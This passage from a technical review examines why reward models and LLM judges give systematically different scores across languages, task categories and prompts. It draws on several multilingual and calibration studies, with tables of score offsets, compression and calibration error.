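Prometheus's written feedback helps explain why its averages converged. It gave one good exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback criticized a question about battery life that wasn't in the text. It gave one of the nonsensical exercises 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised a passage about libraries, although the actual passage was about courier companies. In cases like these, the judge misread the answer completely rather than giving everything a cautious 3.

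Misreadings of this kind compress scores on a scale from 1 to 5, because an error can only lower a good answer's 5 or raise a bad answer's 1. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Skywork model's averages also converged and its scores have no fixed top or bottom.

The test has weaknesses. Its bad answers are nonsense, whereas the weaker of two chatbot answers is usually readable and partly right. Writing a reading exercise is also an unusual task. Son and colleagues used only two levels of quality, so they couldn't check whether scores rise steadily between them.

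### What rejected answers can reveal

Zhou and colleagues compared score levels using only the rejected answers, while Son and colleagues also reported averages for good answers. Both found that bad answers score higher in lower-resource languages, so the "higher scores" in Zhou and colleagues' study may be one half of the pattern in *MM-EVAL*. The choice of scorer can't explain the whole disagreement, because both studies tested the same Skywork model.

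Zhou and colleagues do give some evidence of compression. After subtracting each language's average, they measured how widely the reward scores were spread:

| Language | Standard deviation of reward scores |
|---|---|
| Persian | 4.69 |
| Turkish | 4.70 |
| Hindi | 4.70 |
| 17 other languages | 4.88 to 5.39 |
| Portuguese | 5.44 |
| German | 5.44 |
| English | 5.92 |

The spread is 21% narrower in Persian than in English. English also has a clearly wider spread than German and Portuguese, which come next. These figures don't give b directly, because random error also widens the spread. If scores are noisier in Persian, the true slope there is flatter than the table suggests.

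Their averages by category allow another check. These are the reward models' averages for English and Hindi, on the common scale that Zhou and colleagues used:

| Category | English | Hindi | Hindi minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Chat-Hard | −0.82 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Safety | −2.15 | −1.02 | 1.13 |

The difference between Hindi and English scores is much larger in the two categories where English scores are low, as expected if the Hindi scale is compressed. An offset alone would make the difference about the same in every row. A straight line fitted to the four pairs of averages has an offset of about 0.56 and a slope of about 0.64. On this line, Hindi and English scores are equal at about 1.6, which is above every English average in the table. On this reading, the rejected answers come from the part of the scale where Hindi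 scores higher, and sufficiently good answers would score lower in Hindi, as Son and colleagues found.

Four points are weak evidence for a line, especially when each comes from a different kind of task. Something particular to safety questions could produce the same pattern. The pattern also doesn't appear in the LLM judges' scores. Hindi's lead over English was 0.32 in Safety, where English scores were lowest, and 0.42 in Chat, where they were highest.

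Compression alone doesn't explain the reward models' scores well. If scores were only squeezed towards the middle, other languages should fall below English in Chat and Reasoning, where English is above the middle of the scale. But 20 of the other 22 languages scored higher than English in Chat, and 21 did so in Reasoning. These reward models most likely have both an offset and some compression.

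Accuracy also suggests that the scores differ by more than an offset. The same Skywork model ranked 99% of Chat pairs correctly in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. To calculate these figures, Zhou and colleagues had to score the preferred answers too. Averaging those scores by language would show directly whether scores for good answers rise or fall, without a new experiment.

### Translations with a known number of errors

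The best example of a test with several levels of quality comes from machine translation, where automatic metrics score translations much as reward models score answers. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a dataset of translations from English into nine languages: Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Lao, Sinhala, Spanish and Vietnamese.

The dataset starts from 102 English sentences with high-quality human translations. GPT-4o inserted one serious error at a time into each translation by adding something that wasn't in the original, leaving something out, changing the meaning, or leaving a phrase in English. Native speakers checked that each error damaged the meaning and that the rest of the sentence was unchanged. Six languages had two reviewers each, who agreed at least 96% of the time, and only errors that both accepted went into the dataset. Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had one reviewer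 each.

Combining errors that don't overlap gives versions of each sentence with zero to five errors. The number of errors is the reference point for comparing scores across languages. A common scheme for human grading deducts 5 points for each serious error in any language, so a German and a Sinhala translation with three serious errors each should get the same score.

They often don't. *XQ-MEval* reports results for nine metrics, and two of them, COMET and xCOMET, disagree even about which language scores higher:

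| Metric and language | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors | Fall from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, German | 87.4 | 75.8 | 64.4 | 23.0 |
| COMET, Sinhala | 92.5 | 85.9 | 79.6 | 12.9 |
| xCOMET, German | 91.4 | 74.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |
| xCOMET, Sinhala | 69.7 | 37.1 | 20.3 | 49.4 |

COMET scores Sinhala translations higher than German ones, and the Sinhala scores fall more slowly as errors increase. The gap is about 5 points for translations with one error and about 15 for translations with five. A tester who used only bad translations would overestimate the gap for good ones, and testing a reward model only on rejected answers carries the same risk. xCOMET shows the opposite pattern, with Sinhala scoring lower than German and falling faster. The pattern in one metric is therefore weak evidence of the pattern in another, even when both measure translation quality.

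The xCOMET scores for Sinhala also show why two error levels aren't always enough. They fall by 33 points between one error and three, but by only 17 between three and five. A single slope doesn't describe this decline, because it slows as scores approach the bottom of the scale. COMET's scores for both languages fall almost steadily.

For most of the nine metrics, scores differed more across languages as translations got worse. The standard deviation of COMET's scores across languages rose from 2.5% of the average at one error to 7.6% at five. For xCOMET, it rose from 10% to 29%.

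These are translation metrics, so the numbers don't carry over to reward models. But *XQ-MEval* also includes a smaller test, on Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, of two scorers closer to those used for chatbots. ReMedy is a language model trained on human preferences with reward modelling, and GEMBA-MQM prompts a language model to find and grade errors as a human would. Their scores for the same number of errors also varied substantially between languages.

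Another limitation is that the errors are artificial, and five in one sentence can read oddly. Three of the metrics showed a similar pattern on real translations into German and Russian that people had graded. The dataset also assumes that a serious error is equally serious in every language. That seems reasonable for an omitted phrase, and the assumption is one reason the dataset leaves out errors of grammar and style.

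The same method could work for reward models. A developer could take a good answer in several languages, insert between one and five factual errors, and ask native speakers to check each one. This would give values of a and b for each language, with enough error levels to see whether a straight line fits. It wouldn't cover tone or helpfulness, which are harder to damage by a known amount. *XQ-MEval* uses its translations to put each language's scores on a common scale.

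### A case with almost no difference

The results in *CroCo* seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues and of Son and colleagues. Its reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. EuroLLM-9B, an open model for European languages, wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The average scores of the seven languages differed by at most about 0.9 points, while scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6. Answers from the smaller aya-3B scored lower overall, but their scores were just as consistent across languages.

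A difference of 0.9 is small in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that accepts 50% of answers in the lowest-scoring language would accept 56% in the highest-scoring one. The reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested had an average acceptance-rate gap of 33 percentage points.

The choice of languages accounts for part of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues' experiment includes six of *CroCo*'s seven languages, all except Danish. In that experiment, the overall averages of those six cover less than half of the range across all 23 languages (0.50 out of 1.08), and only a quarter without English. *CroCo* has no reward scores for Greek, Hebrew, Arabic or Hindi, the four languages that Zhou and colleagues' reward models scored highest.

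Script alone is a poor guide to how close a language's scores are to those for English. All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, but so do Romanian, Turkish and Czech, which score well above English in Zhou and colleagues' results. Chinese scores are among the closest to English in the same results.

The prompts probably matter too. Most of *CroCo*'s are about coding, reasoning, mathematics and ordinary chat, and Zhou and colleagues also found small differences between languages for these kinds of prompt. Their averages for the six shared languages differ by 0.27 in Chat and 0.26 in Reasoning, compared with 0.66 in Safety and 0.81 in Chat-Hard.

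*CroCo*'s newer scorer may also have smaller offsets. Running it on the parallel items that Zhou and colleagues used would test this.

The biggest problem is that EuroLLM wrote new answers in each language for *CroCo*, so the answers are not parallel and may differ in quality. If the Danish answers were on average 1 point worse than the English ones, and the reward model added 1 point to every Danish answer's score, the average scores in the two languages would be identical.

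An average can also hide compression. EuroLLM's 64 answers to each prompt include good and bad ones, and compressing their scores towards the middle would narrow the spread but could leave the average unchanged. The spreads in *CroCo* are similar in all seven languages. This is some evidence against strong compression in these languages, unless EuroLLM's answers vary more in quality in the languages where the reward model compresses scores. None of this undermines the method in *CroCo*, which needs the scores mainly to rank answers to the same prompt.

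### When the generated text differs in quality

The same difficulty is easier to see in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*. Six language models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with English for comparison, and GPT-5-mini graded 100 conversations per model in each language.

Scores were lower in the three Finno-Ugric languages than in English, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. The six models' average grammar scores ranged from 3.91 to 3.99 in English and from 1.50 to 3.17 in Estonian. The simplest explanation is that the models wrote worse Estonian than English. Three native speakers read 100 of the Estonian conversations and found them mostly logical but unnatural, with phrases that seemed to come from English. The judge may also have been too harsh or too lenient in Estonian, but we can't tell from these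 averages.

The judge's ratings of grammar and fluency put the six models in much the same order in each language, but they were stable only in that sense. For coherence, the reported rank correlations were −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian.

The study's finding that coherence rankings change between languages is doubtful, because its table of averages shows nearly the same order of models in all three. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are at the top, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral, with Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. An appendix also describes the coherence rankings as stable between Finnish and Hungarian, which contradicts the main text. The study has stronger evidence that grammar and fluency rankings carry over between these languages.

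Its English scores are bunched far more tightly than the Estonian ones. The English conversations were so good that nearly all of them scored close to the maximum, which left no room for differences between the models to appear. Comparing the spreads alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the judge compresses English scores.

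## Finding out why the scores differ

A developer who finds that a reward model scores Hindi answers higher than English ones needs to know why. If machine translation of the test items caused the difference, scores for answers that people write in Hindi may need no correction. If the model's training caused it, the difference will appear in ordinary use too. The possible causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Models are usually trained on less text in lower-resource languages, their tokenisers (the software that cuts text into units) split text in those languages into more pieces, and machine translation into them is often worse.

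### The scorer's uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model has a looser standard in languages where it is less certain what good text looks like. To measure uncertainty, they used the language model underlying each reward model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The summed negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer with T tokens is

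NLL = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token T)].

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A high total means the model gave the answer a low probability.

Researchers often divide this total by the number of tokens so that a text doesn't seem more surprising just because it is longer, but Zhou and colleagues chose not to. They argue that an unfamiliar language increases both the total surprise and the number of tokens, so dividing would hide the effect. Because the answers have the same content in every language, Zhou and colleagues take a higher total to mean that the language itself is harder for the model.

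Averaged over the four reward models, languages with a higher NLL also had higher scores, with a Spearman correlation of +0.81. But the figures for one of the models, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, raise a doubt about what the total measures. The token counts below are the summed NLL divided by the NLL per token, and the scores are averages over the four categories on the common scale:

| Language | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Approximate tokens | Average score |
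|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 0.25 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | −0.32 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 0.26 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | −0.30 |

The NLL per token is almost the same in every language, so the total mostly reflects the number of tokens. The NLL per token is also implausibly high. Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would give an average of 11.8, and a working language model should average much less. The Skywork model built on Gemma has far lower totals for the same answers, between 559 and 954. The calculation for the other models may have been faulty, for example because the word-prediction layer didn't match the rest of the network. For the Gemma model, the correlation between NLL and score was +0.51.

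Arabic and Italian have nearly equal summed NLLs and token counts, but URM scores Arabic 0.58 higher, about half the difference between Hebrew and English. Neither measure can explain Arabic's higher score.

Other measures of uncertainty don't depend on token probabilities. URM predicts five separate attributes of an answer, and languages in which these predictions disagreed more had higher scores (correlation +0.73). URM builds its score from the same five predictions, which weakens this evidence. For two LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgments of each answer and measured how much their meanings varied. This variation correlated with score at +0.68 and +0.65 across languages, but only +0.19 and +0.24 across individual answers. These results support some link between score and uncertainty, but they don't show that one causes the other.

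### Links between languages and within them

The correlation of +0.81 also hides wide variation. When Zhou and colleagues calculated it separately for each combination of reward model and category, it ranged from −0.66 to +0.86 and averaged +0.38. Nine of the 16 correlations were significantly positive and one was significantly negative.

To see whether uncertainty accounts for the whole language effect, they fitted three equations to the scores in each combination:

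1. score = constant + β × NLL
2. score = a separate constant for each language
3. score = a separate constant for each language + β × NLL

If NLL explained all the differences between languages, the third equation would fit no better than the first. It fitted significantly better in 15 of the 16 combinations, so language still predicts scores after controlling for NLL. Uncertainty could still be the cause, because NLL is a poor measure of it and whatever uncertainty NLL misses will look like an effect of language.

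Language alone explained between 0.7% and 16.5% of the variation in scores, and no more than 5.5% in 13 of the 16 combinations. Most of the variation comes from differences between answers. Even a small share can matter when a global threshold is used. In the earlier example, where two languages' scores were offset by 3 points, language explains only 8% of the variation but produces a gap of 23 percentage points in acceptance rates.

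Zhou and colleagues then looked at answers within a single language. If surprise itself raised scores, more surprising Hindi answers should score higher than less surprising Hindi ones. The table gives the number of languages, out of 23, in which scores rose or fell significantly as NLL increased:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 3 rose | 23 rose | 23 rose | 2 rose, 1 fell |
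| Skywork (Gemma) | 1 rose | 3 fell | 23 rose | 2 rose |
| Skywork (Llama) | 7 fell | 16 fell | 19 rose | 16 rose |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 fell | 23 fell | 8 rose | 23 rose |

For the two Llama-based models, more surprising answers scored lower in the two chat categories and higher in Reasoning and Safety.

Languages with higher average NLL can have higher average scores even when answers with higher NLL score lower within each language. Suppose two English answers have NLLs of 3,000 and 4,000 and score 1 and 0, while two Hebrew answers have NLLs of 8,000 and 10,000 and score 3 and 2. Hebrew has the higher average NLL and the higher average score, but in each language the answer with the higher NLL scores lower. NLL differs between languages because of tokenisation and how much of each language was in the model's training data. Within a language, it differs because some answers are longer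 or more unusual than others. These two sources of variation can affect the score differently.

This also affects the third equation, which estimates β only from differences within languages. In Chat-Hard, URM's scores fall as NLL rises, so the equation would predict lower scores for Hebrew than for English. Hebrew scores higher, so language accounts for more of the variation when added to NLL (6.9%) than on its own (3.2%).

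### Length and tokenisation

Summed NLL mostly reflects the number of tokens, so the reward models might simply favour longer inputs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in English. They gave five reward models maths questions, each with a wrong and a correct answer, and varied the length of the correct answer from about 170 to 480 words. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones did the opposite, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

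Length bias therefore has no fixed direction, and a general preference for long texts is unlikely to explain why languages with more tokens score higher. But having more words is different from having words that the tokeniser splits into more pieces. A direct test of tokenisation would score the same English answers twice, once tokenised normally and once with their words split into more tokens, so that only the number of tokens changes.

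### Translation flaws and real differences in quality

Another possible cause is a bias towards the style of machine translation, and there is evidence of it in one LLM judge, GPT-4o. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o would choose a human-written text or a version of it that had been through machine translation. The test used 200 items in each of 30 languages, showed each pair in both orders, and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o showed little preference for the machine version in high-resource languages but a much stronger one in low-resource languages.

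If reward models share this preference, it could raise scores most in the languages with the least text. The experiment doesn't establish that, because GPT-4o compared two texts in the same language. Preferring machine-translated Hindi to human Hindi doesn't imply scoring it above the English original. The machine versions that GPT-4o chose also tended to be more predictable than the human ones in the same language, whereas Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in less predictable languages.

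Translation can make reward models less accurate even when the text ends up in English. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts and answers into Spanish and back five times. Pairwise accuracy fell from 90% to 75% for the Llama-based Skywork model and from 85% to 73% for URM, both of which Zhou and colleagues also tested. Across the benchmark's rewordings, the raw scores often changed a lot too. Five round trips damage the text more than a single pass through Google Translate, but the method would make a good control. A tester could translate the English items into Hindi and back, then check whether their scores rise towards the Hindi level.

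Human translation would be a better control. Gureja and colleagues assumed that Google Translate comes close to human quality and didn't test whether human translations would change their results. Scoring human and machine translations of the same few hundred answers would show how much of the offset comes from the translation method.

Real differences in quality are a less likely explanation for the higher scores, because Google Translate would have to make weak English answers better, and improve them more in Greek and Hebrew than in Spanish. Native speakers could check this by rating the translations. Their ratings matter because a scorer's own average is poor evidence of quality. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared ratings by native speakers and LLM judges for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The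 native speakers' average ratings ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the LLM judges' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. On the quality of the language, the LLM judges rated the base version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, above the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked them the other way round.

Bilingual raters would be best for comparing languages. Separate groups of Hindi and English speakers might use a five-point scale differently, in which case their ratings would have the same problem as the reward scores.

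### What a scorer learns from its training data

The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment on COMET, the translation metric that scored German and Sinhala so differently in *XQ-MEval*. COMET is trained on human grades of past translations, and average grades vary widely by language pair, from 0.51 (German to Czech) to 0.91 (Hindi to Bengali). In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that a single model trained on all these grades would learn the typical grade for each pair as well as how to recognise a good translation.

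They tested this by removing either the lowest or the highest quarter of the grades for one translation direction, retraining the metric, and scoring the same test translations each time:

| Training data | Average score, English to German | Average score, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| All grades | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Lowest German grades removed | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Highest German grades removed | 0.765 | 0.764 |
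| Lowest Chinese grades removed | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Highest Chinese grades removed | 0.772 | 0.751 |

Scores always moved in the expected direction for the language whose training data changed. They sometimes moved for the other language too, but without a clear pattern, and the smallest changes could be chance differences between training runs. Because only the training data changed, this is evidence of a causal effect. A scorer can learn a prior for a language, meaning an expectation about the score before considering the text's quality.

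Even an arbitrary label can create such a prior. In another test, Zouhar and colleagues put the year of each translation in front of the text during training. Translations from 2019 had lower average grades than those from 2021. The trained model then scored the same test set 0.737 with the label "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". A model could learn a prior from language in the same way, since the language of a text is at least as easy to recognise as a year.

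The result applies most directly to scorers trained on grades. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no average grade for Hindi to learn, but it could still acquire an offset indirectly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that some superficial features are unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected answers in the Skywork preference data, and suggested that reward models exaggerate such patterns. A model trained mainly on English pairs might learn to give lower scores for the typical faults of rejected English answers but detect the same faults less reliably in Ukrainian. Rejected answers would then score higher in Ukrainian, compressing the scale there.

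The underlying language model may also matter. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built on, regardless of their preference data. Zhang and colleagues, who created the CARB benchmark, suspect that a reward model scores most consistently in the languages that dominated its pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. The model that was fairly even-handed for Chinese prompts was built on Qwen, and the two that favoured English were built on Llama and Gemma. Three models are too few to separate the effect of pretraining from that of their other differences.

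### An experiment that could settle it

Almost all the evidence about reward models and language is still correlational. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted into a stronger test, although it concerns words for values rather than languages. Reward models were trained from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on different sources and amounts of preference data. At first, the Llama models leaned towards words about agency and the Gemma models towards words about communion. More preference data reduced the difference, while the source of the data mattered little. Among reward models that another team had already trained, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

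Researchers could train two reward models from each of several base models, one on English preference pairs and one on the same number of pairs balanced across languages. Each reward model would then score the same items, including good answers, translated by humans into each language. Repeating the training runs would show how much the score offsets between languages vary by chance. If the offsets shrank with balanced data, the preference data would be at least part of the cause. If they differed mainly by base model, pretraining would be the better explanation.

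To test separately whether uncertainty raises scores, researchers could train one copy of a base model on much more Hindi text, then train both it and an unmodified copy on the same English preferences. If uncertainty does raise scores, the copy with more Hindi training should score the same Hindi answers lower, at least relative to its English scores.

If balanced data didn't shrink the offsets, the result would be harder to interpret, because a reward model could learn to rank Hindi answers as accurately as English ones and still keep its offset.

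## Comparing scores across tasks, prompts and kinds of input

Preference data doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so score levels can differ between two English prompts, just as they can between an English prompt and its Hindi translation. A score of 3 might therefore mean a good answer to a chat question but a poor answer to a maths problem or a dangerous request.

### Chat, maths and safety

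Zhou and colleagues scored four categories of prompt, so their results also show how scores vary by task. These are the averages for English:

| Scorer | Chat | Reasoning | Chat-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.67 | −1.49 | −1.10 |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.18 | −2.47 |
| Skywork (Gemma) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.13 | −2.29 |
| Skywork (Llama) | −0.21 | 0.05 | −2.09 | −2.72 |
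| Average of the four reward models | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.82 | −2.15 |
| Average of the four LLM judges (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 2.59 |

In one language, the reward models' average is 2.61 higher for Chat than for Safety, and in each of the other 22 languages the gap is at least 1.88. The widest gap between two languages within one category is 1.62, between Greek and English in Chat-Hard. These averages therefore vary more by task than by language.

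One unit on this scale is about one standard deviation of a model's 92 averages, one for each combination of language and category. Scores for individual answers vary more than these averages do, so chat and safety answers could still overlap considerably in score despite the gap of 2.61.

The bigger problem is that the answers differ in quality across tasks. Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected answers. A rejected chat answer may be the weaker of two decent ones, while a rejected safety answer may help someone do harm. A good scorer should give the harmful answer a much lower score. The LLM judges' average scores also drop in Safety, even though their rubric sets the same scale for every task. This suggests that scores drop at least partly because the rejected safety answers are worse.

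Parallel items can't show whether scores mean the same thing across tasks. A translator can put an English question into Hindi and keep its content, but nobody can turn a chat question into a maths problem and keep the quality of the answer the same.

The disagreements between reward models are better evidence that score levels are arbitrary, because all four models scored the same answers. URM scored the Chat-Hard answers lower on average than the Safety ones, while the other three scored them higher. BTRM scored Reasoning below Chat-Hard, and the other three scored it above. At most one of these orders can match the true quality of the answers. A developer who applied one cut-off to all four categories would be strictest on Chat-Hard with URM and on Safety with the others.

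### Differences between prompts

Human ratings can make up for the lack of parallel items, since people can rate answers to different prompts on the same scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used such ratings to measure what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts. This share is 0 if every prompt has the same average score, and 1 if scores vary between prompts but not among answers to the same prompt.

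| Dataset | Human ratings | Scorers |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six reward models) |
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 scorers) |

The estimate for human ratings on HelpSteer2 is effectively zero, and is slightly negative only because of sampling error. Noise in the ratings hides some of the real differences between prompts. Correcting for it raises the human share on HelpSteer to between 0.32 and 0.42, still below that of every scorer. The prompt therefore affects the scores more than it affects people's opinion of the answers. The judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 also had shares of about 0.5 on HelpSteer2, so this isn't limited to reward models.

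Some of this variation is informative. On HelpSteer, the scorers' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same question share a topic and style. So a scorer can score a group of answers high or low for reasons almost unrelated to their quality.

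*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which graded answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in its grades and 81% of the variation in the reference labels. The grades and labels correlated at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between each prompt's average grade and its average label, which is within the range that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found.

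A moderate overall correlation can therefore make a judge look better at ranking than it is. When Landesberg used GPT-5's grades to choose the best of four answers, this achieved 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random. Tied grades were a large part of the reason. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly raised the figure from 21% to 61%.

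When scores were used to filter data, by contrast, most of the loss came from comparisons across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of HelpSteer answers and compared their ratings with those of the best possible selection. Choosing the right number of answers from each prompt, without changing any within-prompt ranking, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06. These figures overstate the achievable gains because the best possible selection takes advantage of chance errors in the ratings.

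### Scoring against a reference answer

One way to remove the constant is to compare each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues replace the raw score r(x, a) with

u(x, a) = log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, reference)).

The part inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the answer to the reference.

The choice of reference determines what the new score means. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless for almost any prompt. Refusals are a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 answers to each training prompt from the model they were about to train. They used these answers to predict the score that 85% of the model's answers to a prompt would fall below, and made that score the reference.

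This method also helps to combine scores for different qualities. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw leads over the references add up to 4.4 for both answers, so high harmlessness can offset low helpfulness. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. This product is the chance of beating both references if the two judgments are independent.

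In their experiments, subtracting the reference without the logarithm made no difference to training, as theory predicts for a constant that depends only on the prompt. Using the logarithm with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than training on raw scores. A score of zero may be much harder to reach on some prompts than on others.

Scores measured against a reference are comparable across prompts only if the references are equally good. Suppose the answers to an easy question deserve ratings of 4 and 3, the answers to a hard question deserve 2 and 1, and a scorer gives exactly these ratings. Subtracting each question's average leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for both questions. A filter would then treat the mediocre answer to the hard question as equal to the excellent answer to the easy one.

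This seems to be why subtracting typical scores made Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selections worse. They estimated each prompt's typical score from 12 answers by two small language models. The subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers. The new answers had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. The average rating of the whole selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending partly on which language models had written the reference answers.

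The two studies don't conflict, because Wang and colleagues were training a model, which involves comparing answers to the same prompt. A developer who filters answers across prompts needs references of known quality, and the quality of a model's own typical answers isn't known.

### Similar accuracy on familiar inputs

Reward models that perform equally well on familiar inputs can disagree on new ones. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five versions of the base model that differed only in their pretraining random seed. On inputs like the training data, the 25 models had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

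Eisenstein and colleagues then had the reward models choose the best of 16 new answers. On two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Arbitrary constants can't explain this, because the models disagreed about ranking. They also argue from the formula that score levels can differ between reward models, but they didn't measure this.

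Averaging several reward models reduces such disagreements but doesn't remove errors that the models share. In one experiment, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After training on the average of five reward models, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, training on their average approaches the result of training on their shared bias. Averaging therefore wouldn't fix a cut-off that is too lenient in Hindi if most of the reward models score Hindi too high.

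### Calibrated preferences on new inputs

A Bradley–Terry reward model is calibrated if the preference probabilities it predicts match how often each response is preferred. For example, among pairs in which it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 80% of the time.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. A tester sorts the pairs into bins by the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the answer it favours, and calculates

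error = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a model is 90% confident about 60 pairs and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident about another 40 pairs and gets 55% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how translation affects this error. They used an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and pairs of English summaries, which they machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The prompts were the texts to summarise.

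| Translated part | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompt and answers | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers caused most of the decline. Translating only the prompt made the model slightly less accurate but better calibrated, so accuracy and calibration don't always fall together. This was clearer when LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. A model can therefore have a low calibration error simply because it is guessing and its confidence is suitably low.

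The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one small model from 2023 and three languages with plenty of available text, and some of the drop in accuracy may come from poor translations.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested newer reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the correct answer out of four. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely in Safety and in Focus, which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers, and least closely in maths and in following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in maths or in following instructions can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there. They compared each model's overall calibration with its accuracy in each category, so the results don't show whether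 its probabilities are less reliable for maths than for safety.

There is also a possible flaw in the calculation. The paper's appendix converts scores to probabilities by dividing each score by the sum of all four. For Bradley–Terry scores, the correct formula is

P(answer i is best) = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over the four answers).

For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, a softmax gives the first answer a 71% chance, and adding 100 to every score doesn't change that. The formula in the appendix gives the same answer 50% before the addition and 25% after it. If the experiment used the appendix formula, its calibration errors partly reflect arbitrary constants in the scores.

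Even perfectly calibrated preference predictions don't determine the level of a reward model's scores. Suppose a model scores two chat answers 5 and 4, and two answers to a dangerous request −20 and −21. Its predictions for both pairs may be exactly right, yet a cut-off at zero would reject both answers to the dangerous request, even if one of them is a proper refusal.

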